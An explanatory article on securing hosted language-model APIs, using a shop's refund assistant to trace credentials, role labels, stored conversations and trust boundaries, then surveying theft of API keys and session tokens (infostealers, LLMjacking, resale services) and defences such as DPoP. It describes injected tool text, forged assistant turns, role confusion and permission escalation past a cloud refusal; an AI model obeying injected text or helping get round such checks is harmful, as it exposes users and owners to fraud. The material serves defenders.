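# Security of hosted language-model APIs: stolen credentials, tampered conversations and the trust boundary between client and server

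## What happens in a call to a hosted model, and who controls each part

A hosted language model is one that a company, called the provider, runs on its own computers and offers to others over a network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers. Other companies write applications that use the model, such as a customer-service chat or a coding tool. The people who use an application are its end users, and most of them never deal with the provider. The application communicates with the provider through an application programming interface (API), a published format for requests and replies. The application sends text, the model produces a continuation, and the provider charges for both by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one.

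Most of what the model reads in a call comes from outside the provider's control. The application's developer wrote some of it, an end user typed some of it, and some came from a database or a web page. Even the model's own earlier replies often come back to it from someone else's computer. An attacker may try to steal, forge, rewrite or replay any of these pieces. Replaying means resending a genuine, unaltered item in a place or at a time it was not meant for. The damage depends on who holds each piece and what the receiving party checks.

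### One question, at least two requests

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant on its website. The assistant has a tool, refund(order_id, amount), a function in the shop's own software that pays a customer back. The shop requires a human employee to approve any refund above 50 euros. A customer signs in, writes that the coffee grinder from order 1047 arrived broken, and asks for her 80 euros back.

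Her browser sends this message to the shop's server with a session token, a secret that the server gave the browser when she logged in, usually stored in a cookie. The server uses the token to find her account. It then creates a new request to the provider and attaches the shop's API key, which is also secret. The provider's computers check the key, assemble the model's input, run the model and send back the result.

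That result may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and proposes arguments for it, in this case `refund` with the order number and the amount. The model cannot issue the refund itself. The shop's server reads the call, runs the function or declines to, and sends the outcome to the provider in a second request, as a tool result. The model then writes the reply that the server passes on to the browser. Some tools run on the provider's side instead. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, the model can use web search, file search or a code interpreter several times within one API request.

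### The parts of a request

In the format of Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the shop's first request would look roughly like this:

```
POST /v1/messages
x-api-key: THE-SHOPS-SECRET-KEY

{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 1024,
  "system": "You help customers of a household-goods shop.
             Refunds above 50 euros need a colleague's approval.",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "refund",
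    "description": "Pays money back for an order.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "order_id": {"type": "string"},
        "amount":   {"type": "number"}
      }
    }
  }],
  "messages": [{
    "role": "user",
    "content": "The grinder from order 1047 arrived broken.
                Can I have my 80 euros back?"
  }]
}
```

The second line holds the credential. An API key is a long-lived bearer credential, a secret that grants access to whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity. The customer's session token is also a bearer credential, but it has a shorter life. Providers differ only in the header that carries the key: x-api-key in Anthropic's *Working with messages*, x-goog-api-key in Google's *Interactions API*, and for OpenAI an Authorization header with the word "Bearer" before the key. The provider uses the key to identify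 which account to charge, but the key does not identify the customer with the broken grinder. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes an optional header that attributes a request to a user profile, but the calling software fills it in, so the provider must rely on the shop for its accuracy.

The shop's developers set the next fields. They pick the model and cap the length of its output with max_tokens. They may add sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each text token is; Anthropic's *Class*, the reference page for the Ruby library, lists temperature, top_p and top_k. The system field holds the system instructions, which give the model its job and the rules for it. The tools field holds the tool definitions, which give the name, purpose and arguments of each function the model may request. A tool definition describes a function but contains no code, and the provider cannot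 check whether the shop's function matches the description.

The `messages` field holds the conversation history, with each turn labelled by a role such as user or assistant. The first request has one turn. The second has three pieces: the customer's message, the model's tool call, and the tool result written by the shop's software. An identifier (`call_id` in OpenAI's format) links the result to its call. A tool result can contain text from other people. If the assistant also has a tool that fetches the order record, for example, the record may include a note that the courier typed at the door. The shop's server sends all of this to the provider in one request and could have changed any of it. Anthropic explicitly tells developers that they may write earlier assistant turns themselves.

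The reply can contain text, tool calls and a reasoning block, which holds the model's hidden intermediate reasoning. OpenAI encrypts these blocks by default, and an application that manages its own conversation history stores them and sends them back without reading them.

### Role labels and the single sequence

A language model takes in one sequence of text tokens and predicts how it continues, so the provider's software has to write out the whole request, including the role labels, as one sequence before the model runs. Role labels therefore don't work like the file permissions in an operating system. When a file is read-only, software refuses every attempt to write to it, however the attempt is worded.

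OpenAI has published the format that does this for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each message consists of a reserved marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The format also writes tool definitions as text, in a notation close to the TypeScript programming language, and puts them in the same message as the developer's instructions. A tool's result follows in a message labelled with the tool's name. The sequence ends with the beginning of an assistant message, which the model then completes. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and it must also have room for the output and any reasoning.

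OpenAI ranks the roles of these models in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool to resolve conflicts between instructions. (The developer role holds what Anthropic's format puts in the system field.) No component outside the model enforces this ranking. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's account of the document that sets out how its models should behave, explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the company instructs the model to put higher levels first. A role label also doesn't prove who wrote a turn, because software assigns the label. An early version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) noted that the application sets the role externally, and described the user role as a place for end users' input or any other data the model should have.

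Models often follow the labels, but not always. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,688 scenarios, most of which set an instruction against one of higher priority. On average, the models followed the system instruction in 84.6% of cases where the user's message challenged it, and followed the user's requirements in 69.6% of cases where text returned by a tool contradicted them. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. In conflicts between system and user, compliance was lowest for limits on which tools the model may call. The shop's rule is similar, but it limits a tool's argument, and the benchmark counts such limits separately. The scenarios come from templates and have a single user turn, whereas a real customer can try again.

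*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the weak results on tool output in the benchmark. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the label. Then they took user messages from real conversations and labelled them as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave the user role a score of 76 to 88% and the tool role no more than 20%, so the style of the text outweighed its label. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate style from label better.

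The reserved markers are harder to abuse than the style, because software can search a customer's text for them. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that OpenAI's interface returned an error for text containing such markers. They also found that models recognise a conversation by its meaning and do not parse the format strictly, which limits the protection a marker filter can give. The sentence about 50 euros in the shop's system field has the same weakness. It makes an unapproved refund less likely, but the code behind `refund` must check the amount to rule one out.

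### Where the conversation is kept

The model retains nothing between requests. Snyk's *How chat memory manipulation can ruin your AI system* explains that a chat assistant only appears to remember a conversation because the application stores the earlier turns and sends them again with each request. An API that leaves this work to the caller is called stateless, and Anthropic's is stateless by default. If the customer's tenth message is "yes, please", the shop's server has to send all the earlier turns with it, and what "yes" means to the model depends entirely on what the server sends. Anyone who can alter the stored turns can therefore change what her "yes" refers to, as Snyk demonstrated on a car-rental company's booking assistant.

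A stateful API keeps the history on the provider's side and gives the caller an identifier for it. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a caller can send the old turns itself, name the previous response by its identifier, or create a conversation object with a lasting identifier. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default but doesn't apply this limit to conversation objects. Google recommends the interface described in its *Interactions API* for all new projects, and this interface also stores the history unless the caller sets store=false. Anthropic has a trial feature called message threads. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

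Even with a "stateful" API, the model needs the whole history in its context on every turn, so OpenAI bills all the earlier input again each time. When a request continues from a previous response, OpenAI does not carry over that response's top-level instructions, and the application must send them again. If a shop relied on this chaining and sent its refund rule only in the first request's instructions, its assistant would not have the rule from the second request on. According to Schmid's *Gemini Interactions API Quick Start*, Google's interface preserves only the history, so the application must send tools and generation settings with every request.

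A provider can keep a copy of a conversation even when its API is stateless. OpenAI stores exchanges over its older Chat Completions interface by default for new accounts, even though callers have to send the history themselves. Any party that holds a copy could leak it, regardless of who supplies the context for the next turn.

Developers use the word "session" for two things that need separate checks. One is a login, the period during which the shop's server accepts a browser's session token as proof that requests come from a particular customer. The other is a conversation, a series of turns that the model reads together. One login can cover several conversations, and a conversation can outlast the login or continue on another device. A conversation's identifier does not prove who is making a request. In Google's interface, a request with an interaction's identifier and an API key fetches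 the earlier turns, and nothing in the request identifies the customer. If the shop's server accepts that identifier from a browser, it must check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer, because the provider has no record of the customer's identity.

### Trust boundaries and five attackers

Four properties help distinguish the possible failures. Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read the data. Integrity means nobody has changed the data undetected. Authenticity means the data comes from its stated source. Authorisation means whoever makes a request has the right to the requested action. A request can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the customer's message may arrive unread by others and unchanged, from a browser authenticated to her account, but she still has no right to approve her own 80-euro refund.

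A trust boundary is the point where data passes from a party that could have altered it to a party that must decide whether to rely on it. In the shop's case, one lies between the browser and the shop's server, and another between that server and the provider. The courier's note crosses a third when it enters the context, and the model's output crosses a fourth when it enters the shop's software. Developers can easily miss the fourth because the tool call arrives over an encrypted connection from a company the shop pays and trusts, but the tool call's arguments depend on everything in the context, including the courier's note.

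The table below compares five attackers across the parts of the exchange. It applies when the shop's server holds the API key and the conversation history, and the browser sends only the newest message. An intermediary (a gateway or router) is a service that receives model requests and forwards them to one or more providers. A tenant is one of several customers who share the same servers, in this case another customer of the provider.

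| Attacker | Can read | Can alter | Can replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a stolen credential | With the shop's API key: stored conversations within the key's reach. With a session token: that customer's conversations | With the API key: every field of new requests at the shop's expense. With a session token: new messages in the customer's name | The credential itself, until it expires or the shop revokes it |
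| Malicious end user | Their own conversation; system instructions and tool definitions if the model repeats them | The wording of their own messages | Their own earlier messages, such as a refund request that has already succeeded |
| Author of third-party text | Nothing directly; at most what the model sends out through a tool | The text they wrote, wherever the application fetches it | The same text, in every conversation that fetches it |
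| Operator of an intermediary | All unencrypted content in both directions, and any credential that passes through | Every field of the request and the reply, tool calls included | Whole requests and replies, with any encrypted reasoning blocks inside them |
| Another tenant | Nothing, unless shared storage or a shared cache leaks | Nothing, unless an access check on stored state fails | Another account's identifiers or encrypted items, if they obtain them and the provider does not tie them to the account |

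The operator of an intermediary, such as a gateway, has the widest reach of any party in the table, because network encryption protects each connection separately and the gateway decrypts the traffic from one before sending it over the next. An operator who cannot read an encrypted reasoning block can still pass it on, drop it or send it twice.

One person can occupy several rows. A customer who also writes product reviews is an end user in her own chat and a source of third-party text in other users' conversations, so her messages and her reviews carry different labels. The entry on system instructions calls for some pessimism. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) states that end users see only the rendered conversation, not the labelled messages behind it, but the leaks reported in its title are reason enough to keep passwords and keys out of the system field.

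### If the browser calls the provider directly

Some applications skip the server and send requests to the provider directly from a script in the web page. This puts the API key in the browser, where anyone can copy it using the developer tools. If the shop does this, a customer can read the system instructions in her browser's traffic without having to extract them from the model. She can also delete the sentence about 50 euros, switch to a more expensive model, write assistant turns herself or supply a tool result that no tool produced. With Anthropic's recent models, she can also add system messages in the middle of a conversation, which have the same authority as the system field.

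With a stateful API, the damage extends to other customers. The provider sees only one account and one key, so a customer who obtains the identifier of someone else's conversation can fetch that conversation just as the shop could. The end user gains everything in the API-key half of the table's first row. The positions of the courier and of an intermediary on the route hardly change.

A shop that calls the model directly from the browser still needs a server, because the function that moves the money must run on a machine the shop controls. The browser has to send the refund request to that machine, and the shop then has only the browser's report of what the model proposed. Langdock, whose gateway forwards requests to Anthropic's models, blocks requests from browsers to protect its customers' keys. This discourages developers from calling the model from the browser, but someone who has already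 copied a key out of a page can still send it from an ordinary program.

Wei and colleagues distinguished callers of an API, who can set the history as they like, from users of a web interface, who can only add a message. The shop's customers are in the second group only as long as the shop's server prevents them from changing the history. If the browser stores the conversation and the server forwards any list of turns it receives, a customer can write every turn in the history, including those labelled as the assistant's, even though the API key stays secret.

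## How API keys and login sessions are stolen and used

Storing the API key on the shop's server keeps it from customers, but copies usually exist elsewhere, for instance in a developer's configuration file or in an outside tool that calls the model for the shop. Employees may also have accounts on a provider's own site, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and their browsers hold session tokens for those accounts. Thieves collect both keys and session tokens. In August 2026 Anthropic signed Claude users out because someone was using stolen sessions. The same year, thieves ran up as much as a million dollars in charges at some companies.

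### Why a stolen session works without the password

With two-factor authentication, a site asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, before it gives the browser a session cookie. Help Net Security explained in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) that a site treats an attacker who replays a copy of that cookie as a user who has already logged in. The attacker therefore needs neither the password nor the code. A stronger second factor doesn't help, because the site asks for it only at login.

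An ordinary session cookie holds a string with no meaning of its own, which the server looks up in a list of current sessions. If the server deletes the entry, every copy of the cookie stops working, regardless of the expiry date stored in the browser.

A signed web token, usually in the JSON Web Token format, lets a server admit a user without looking up the session in a list. The token contains the user's identity and permissions, often with an expiry time, and the server that issues it adds a cryptographic signature that any of the company's servers can check. The signature proves that nobody altered the token, but not who is presenting it, so a thief's copy passes the same check. Some sites also encrypt the token, which stops a thief from reading it but not from replaying it. A server that checks only the signature and expiry time can't cancel a single token early, which is a good reason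 to let such tokens expire within minutes or an hour.

So that users don't have to log in again every hour, the site also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens. OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a user's account, can work this way. A thief who copies only the short-lived token soon loses access, but one who copies the refresh token can keep getting new short-lived tokens until the refresh token expires or the site cancels it. Sites can mark the cookie that holds a refresh token so that scripts in a web page cannot read it, but malware on the user's computer can still steal it.

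Software can use an API key without logging in. A developer creates the key once in the provider's dashboard, and the software then sends it from a server where nobody is present to enter a verification code. Many keys work until someone revokes them, and developers often store them in plain text in a configuration file.

### Malware that copies logins from the browser

An infostealer is malware that copies the passwords, cookies and other credentials that programs have saved on a computer and sends them to its operator. Victims usually install it themselves along with an unofficial download. In a study by Okta, which sells login and identity software, one machine had been infected through a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. Operators bundle the data stolen from each machine into a "log" and sell the logs on criminal forums and messaging channels. Buyers have software that searches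 the logs for login sessions at a chosen service, and Okta found one such program with a menu just for AI services.

Developers' computers hold API keys as well as browser sessions. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of a Google study from September 2026, reports that infostealers such as Lumma and ACRStealer now also target the configuration files of AI tools, where paid API keys are often stored unencrypted.

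Okta's study, published in September 2026, used a single batch of logs that a Telegram channel had given away on 2 August. Sellers release such batches for free to attract subscribers. This one contained a folder for each of 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The researchers searched the folders for login cookies for AI services, counted the distinct ones and noted how many had not reached their expiry date by 2 August.

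| Provider | Distinct tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share unexpired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all services) | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft (all services) | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon (all services) | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 82% | 154 |

Five smaller services, including Character.ai and the coding tool Cursor, had fewer than 100 tokens each. OpenAI is not in the list because Okta counted encrypted web tokens separately. Okta found 2,937 of these, most of them issued by OpenAI. Across signed and encrypted web tokens, 1,843 had not expired.

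A site may reject a token that has not expired. The user may have logged out since the theft, or the site may have ended the session, and neither changes the expiry date in the stolen file. Okta pointed out that some companies watch for such batches and lock the affected accounts, and that others refuse connections from unknown addresses. The 164 Anthropic tokens are therefore an upper limit on the Claude sessions in this batch that a thief could still have used on 2 August.

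Google uses one login for all its services, so a Google token in the first row may belong to someone who reads mail there and has never opened Gemini. Okta concluded that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. On the published counts, that conclusion depends on Google, whose tokens were on 71% of the machines, compared with 7% for Anthropic. Okta did not report how many machines held OpenAI tokens, so the share of machines with a login to a dedicated AI service is unknown.

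The search also found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. They came from at most one machine in 245, which is unsurprising because the malware spreads through pirated games and few players have an API key. The evidence for each key is better than for the cookies because Okta used TruffleHog, an open-source program that can test a suspected key against the service that issued it.

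Okta has a commercial interest in the subject, as its recommendations include its own product for detecting hijacked sessions. This is a bigger concern for the conclusion about "the majority" than for the counts, which anyone with the same batch could repeat. A free sample may also differ from the logs that sellers charge for. The study shows that ordinary stolen data contains many AI logins, but not how many of them thieves used.

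### The Claude session thefts of August 2026

In late August 2026, Anthropic e-mailed some Claude users to explain why it had just signed them out. The e-mail, quoted at length by eSecurity Planet in *Anthropic Warning* (2026), said that a "bad actor" was stealing Claude login sessions from people's computers with common infostealers and using up their paid allowances. Anthropic named five malware families on Windows and one on the Mac. It said that phones and tablets did not appear to have been involved, and that it had no reason to connect the malware with Claude itself. The e-mail added that users might have noticed that their usage limits seemed to refill and then drain while they were away.

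Anthropic ended the sessions, deleted the saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It warned users that the malware could still be on their computers and, if so, would steal their next session the same way. Help Net Security reported that one recipient of the warning traced his infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum.

On 4 August, Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in East Sussex, England, noticed that usage on his $200-a-month Claude subscription was climbing although he wasn't working. The next day he switched off everything connected to Claude, and usage rose again. In the clearest interval, it went from 45% to 55% of his limit. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), which drew on the technology news site TechCrunch, Anthropic investigated and told him that someone had used a compromised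 session key to create access tokens for Claude Code, its coding tool.

This step turns one stolen credential into several. The new tokens are separate from the cookie used to create them, and the account's owner doesn't know they exist. Unless the provider links them to the original session, they can keep working after the owner signs out. In De Swardt's case, Anthropic cancelled both the sessions and the Claude Code tokens on its own servers. It also suspended his paid account, which disrupted his business, and refunded £44.49 for the rest of the subscription period.

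De Swardt disputes that malware infected his machine. He didn't receive the e-mail about infostealers, and Inc. Russia reported that he found no traces of malware. A clean scan is only weak evidence against infection, because some infostealers delete themselves after running. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its investigation pointed to infostealers on users' devices, but it was more cautious about De Swardt's case. *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (Сизов, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company told him an apparently unauthorised outside service had probably used his account to process other people's requests, and that it couldn't establish how the service got in. The evidence fitted either a theft of session data without his knowledge or a connection between his account and an outside service.

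More detailed records might have narrowed down the cause. De Swardt asked for an itemised list of his usage but did not get one. Claude showed him only a rising total, not which session or program was responsible. Other subscribers described similar jumps on Reddit, including one from 11% to 100% in about half an hour. Inc. Russia cautioned that stolen sessions, billing faults or counting errors could each explain such reports. Two people who complained on GitHub, however, published copies of Anthropic's warning about stolen sessions.

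### Keys left in public code and mobile apps

A developer who puts a key in a program's source code may later publish that code or sell an app that contains the key. Anyone can download and unpack an Android app, so a key in an app is hardly better protected than a key in a web page. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who automated the search for such secrets. The operator, whom Anthropic suspects of being an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million distinct Android apps, unpack them and scan them for secrets with TruffleHog. Confirmed secrets of more than a hundred types went straight to a Telegram group. A second set of programs gathered GitHub access tokens. According to Anthropic, the operator used secrets and tokens from these two collections to gain access in most of the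 confirmed breaches.

An API key that was harmless when published can become dangerous later. Developers had placed certain Google Cloud keys in public web pages, where the keys only identified a project for billing. When someone later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, the existing keys also gave access to Gemini, and Google gave no warning. Briefly's *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* reports that a security company searched the public internet for such keys and found 2,863 that worked. Anyone with one of these keys could read uploaded files and cached data and use the model at the project's expense.

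Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it had begun to detect and block attempts to use leaked keys with Gemini. It was unclear at the time whether anyone had exploited this flaw. One Reddit user claimed that a stolen Google Cloud key had led to $82,314.44 in charges over 11 and 12 February 2026, compared with a usual $180 a month. The claim is unverified and doesn't establish how the thief obtained the key.

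### Breached developer tools

Some tools need the user's API key to call a model on the user's behalf. The company that runs such a tool holds all its customers' keys, so a single break-in can expose them all.

OpenCode Console, a web service from the makers of the widely used open-source coding agent OpenCode, was breached on 16 October 2026. Console lets a team share access to models. It stores the team's provider keys and attaches them to requests itself, so individual members never see them. In an e-mail of 17 October, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the company reported unauthorised access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and warned that provider keys saved there may have been exposed. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. Dax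 Raad, a co-founder of the company behind OpenCode, said the breach did not extend to the coding agent itself.

The design protects a team's key from the team's own members but makes Console a more valuable target. Console has to send the actual key to the provider with every request, so its servers must be able to recover the key, and an intruder who gains enough control over them can recover it too. A website, by contrast, can store passwords in a scrambled form that it cannot reverse, because it only has to compare them at login.

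Affected developers reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenCode said reimbursement was still under way.

By 20 October the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in (Global Security Mag, 2026). The size of the breach is hard to judge because 1.4% is a share of Console's users, whose number is not public. OpenCode's chief executive claimed 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers OpenCode as a whole. The purpose of the theft is also disputed. OpenCode called it a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone used the keys to collect a model's answers for training another model. It did not explain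 how it knew this, and some experts consulted by TechCrunch doubted the label. The reported charges would look much the same if the thieves had resold the access.

An attacker may also reach a key through a chain of companies. In March 2026 someone took OAuth tokens from Context.ai, an AI company, and used one to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites for developers. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began to list customers' environment variables, settings that often contain the API keys used by hosted software. TrendAI, a security company, treats these steps as confirmed in its timeline. The timeline also includes a warning from OpenAI to a Vercel customer about a leaked key, but the only evidence for that warning is the customer's own account.

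Attackers also steal credentials through poisoned software packages. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes examples on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. These packages steal credentials from the computer of any developer who installs them. They also infect the code that the developer publishes next, so they spread to more computers without further work by the attacker.

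### Cloud service accounts

Many companies use a model through a large cloud provider, under the same account they use to rent computers, storage and databases. Programs there act under service accounts, which are identities for software and can have their own keys. Anyone who steals a cloud credential with enough permissions can use models in the company's name, even if the company has never used a model itself.

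The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model) in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. At first the thieves used models that the victim had already activated. Later that year, Sysdig saw attackers activating models themselves and recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service on one day in July, according to CyberInsider.

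Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026, based on a report by the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker with a long-term access key for a cloud identity first checked what it permitted. The cloud service refused access to its models, but the attacker was able to use the stolen identity to lift the refusal. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the identity's permissions and completed the remaining requirements for model access in the administrative console. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the service throttled them.

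Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describes several such intrusions that Mandiant handled that year. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in several cases the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake sign-up page for a community of model users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token, so it needed neither the password nor the second factor.

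Once UNC6993 had access, it tried to generate more API keys and enable more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to the report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around the cloud provider's rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to track the cost. In both cases, revoking the originally stolen key would not have been enough.

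### What thieves gain from the access

Some of the largest known bills come from the resale of stolen access. Google's analysts describe one group breaking into companies and another running an "LLM mixer", a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. A mixer called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and the victim's costs came to nearly $1 million.

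Those figures work out to more than 17 calls a second, at a little under two dollars a call. That is a high price for one short question, so the subscribers were probably using expensive models on long inputs or outputs, as coding agents do. The volume also makes a resale operation easy to notice. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

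Investigators traced stolen keys to Jet Night, which is better evidence that the service used them than its low price. Google infers from the price that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys, but a reseller can also save money by quietly supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised, a practice Unit 42 warns of. Similar businesses, often known as transfer stations, advertise openly on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and many of their customers are developers looking for cheap access. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station was using a leaked credential within minutes, and in which the charges approached a million dollars before anyone stopped them.

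Google, Unit 42 and Okta each mention a loss of nearly a million dollars, but some of their accounts may describe the same victim. Companies also call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when the damage is severe, so we can't infer the cost of a typical theft from their cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that total charges reached $1 million "at some organizations" and that the worst daily rate in individual incidents was more than $100,000. The final loss also depends on the provider. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse, but Anthropic and OpenAI refunded at least some of the users in the Claude and OpenCode incidents.

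The practice dates back to at least 2023. SC Media's *Website breach confirmed by Sourcegraph* reported that someone used a leaked administrator token at Sourcegraph, a company that makes coding tools, to let other people call its language model for free that year. Demand seems to have grown since then. According to ITmedia, Google found that the average price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Infor.pl reported that Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, said company accounts sell for good money while private ones are worth little. The low resale value of private accounts may be one reason why the Claude thieves used the allowances of individual subscribers.

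Other thieves use the computation themselves. In a case ITmedia describes, an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on Gemini, requested a larger quota of graphics processors and ran several large machines at the company's expense. Criminals also sell tools that run on stolen keys. The buyer of one hacking program, MONST3R-AI, pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The keys' owners pay for the attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that the seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned hosts. Bitsight, the security firm that found the advertisement, could not verify the claim.

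A stolen key also helps hide an attacker, because an investigation of the misuse begins with the key's innocent owner. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that attackers had taken victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. Over roughly three weeks, they used one of the keys while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic does not say that the attackers chose the key for concealment, and saving money would be motive enough. But three weeks is much longer than the eight hours at Jet Night's victim. A few attackers use far less than a reseller's subscribers, so the owner is less likely to notice the extra cost.

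Finally, the account may give a thief stored conversations to read and, on a chat site, access to any mailbox or document store the user has connected. There is less evidence that thieves read this data than that they resell access. Anthropic's e-mail to Claude users described stolen usage but did not mention anyone reading their chats. In one of the cloud intrusions, however, the attacker with the GitHub token searched the victim's database tables for more API keys and credentials, then had a model answer questions using the company's data.

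## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The company whose keys ended up at Jet Night lost nearly $1 million in less than eight hours, so developers can't rely on noticing the bill in time. They can keep a credential out of thieves' reach, require a second secret alongside it that a thief lacks, limit what it can be used to buy, and prepare to cancel it quickly.

### Keeping the API key away from the browser

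The household-goods shop already has the simplest protection, because its API key stays on its server. The server can fetch the key from a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials in encrypted form, so the key never appears in the source code. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) also recommends leaving on GitHub's push protection, which blocks code containing recognisable secrets before it reaches the repository. Some secrets still reach the repository, and developers should treat those as stolen.

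A customer who can't get the key can still waste the shop's money by asking the support assistant to write software. Google's analysts describe this misuse of support chatbots as low-level theft, according to Help Net Security. The shop's server can limit the number and length of each customer's messages, but the provider can't, because it has no way to tell the customers apart.

Some applications need a direct connection between browser and provider. A live voice conversation, for example, would lag if all the sound passed through the shop's server. In that case the server can check the customer's login, use the API key to request a temporary token from the provider, and pass only the token to the browser. The token should expire within minutes and work for only one model and one type of request. It should also fix the system instructions and tool definitions, because otherwise the customer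 could rewrite them as she could with the API key.

A short-lived token also needs a limit on use. At $35 a second, a five-minute token is worth more than $10,000. A customer who can request another one every five minutes has permanent access, so the shop has to limit how many tokens it gives each customer.

Okta similarly advises developers to let their own tools log in through OAuth and keep the refresh token in the operating system's keychain, instead of pasting an API key into a configuration file. This defeats malware that only searches configuration files. Malware that can act as the tool may still get the refresh token, because the tool has to be able to read it.

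### Signing each request with DPoP

Short-lived tokens are still bearer credentials, so anyone who copies one can use it. Proof of possession adds a private key that the client never sends over the network. The client signs data with this key, and the server uses the matching public key to check the signature. The public key can't produce signatures, so the server can share it freely.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specified how to do this for OAuth tokens. Their proposed internet standard, also known as RFC 9449, works as follows:

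1. The client, for example a coding tool, creates a key pair. It asks the login server for an access token and attaches a proof, a small signed record that includes the public key.
2. The login server checks the signature and issues an access token that it links to this public key.
3. The client signs a new proof for every request to the API. The proof contains the request's web address and method (such as GET or POST), the time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the access token, which is a short fingerprint computed from it.
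4. The API server checks the signature, compares the proof with the actual request, and confirms that the proof's public key is the one linked to the token.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce these proofs. One who also copies a proof, perhaps from a log file, can reuse the pair at the same address until the proof exceeds the server's age limit. Fett and colleagues recommend a limit of seconds or minutes. The server can also store each proof's identifier and reject repeats, but this is difficult when many machines serve one address and share no memory.

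The proof does not cover the request body, which in a model API holds the instructions, the conversation and the choice of model. Most calls also go to the same address with the same method, so someone who intercepts a fresh token and proof could attach a different conversation. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to prevent this, which works against outsiders but not against a gateway that decrypts the traffic.

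Malware on the device can do more, even if a security chip holds the private key. It can't copy the key, but it can have the chip sign proofs as long as the device is online. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A server can block these prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a nonce, a recent unpredictable value that the server chose. Without nonces, short-lived access tokens still limit the damage, because each proof contains the hash of a particular token, and malware can't compute the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet.

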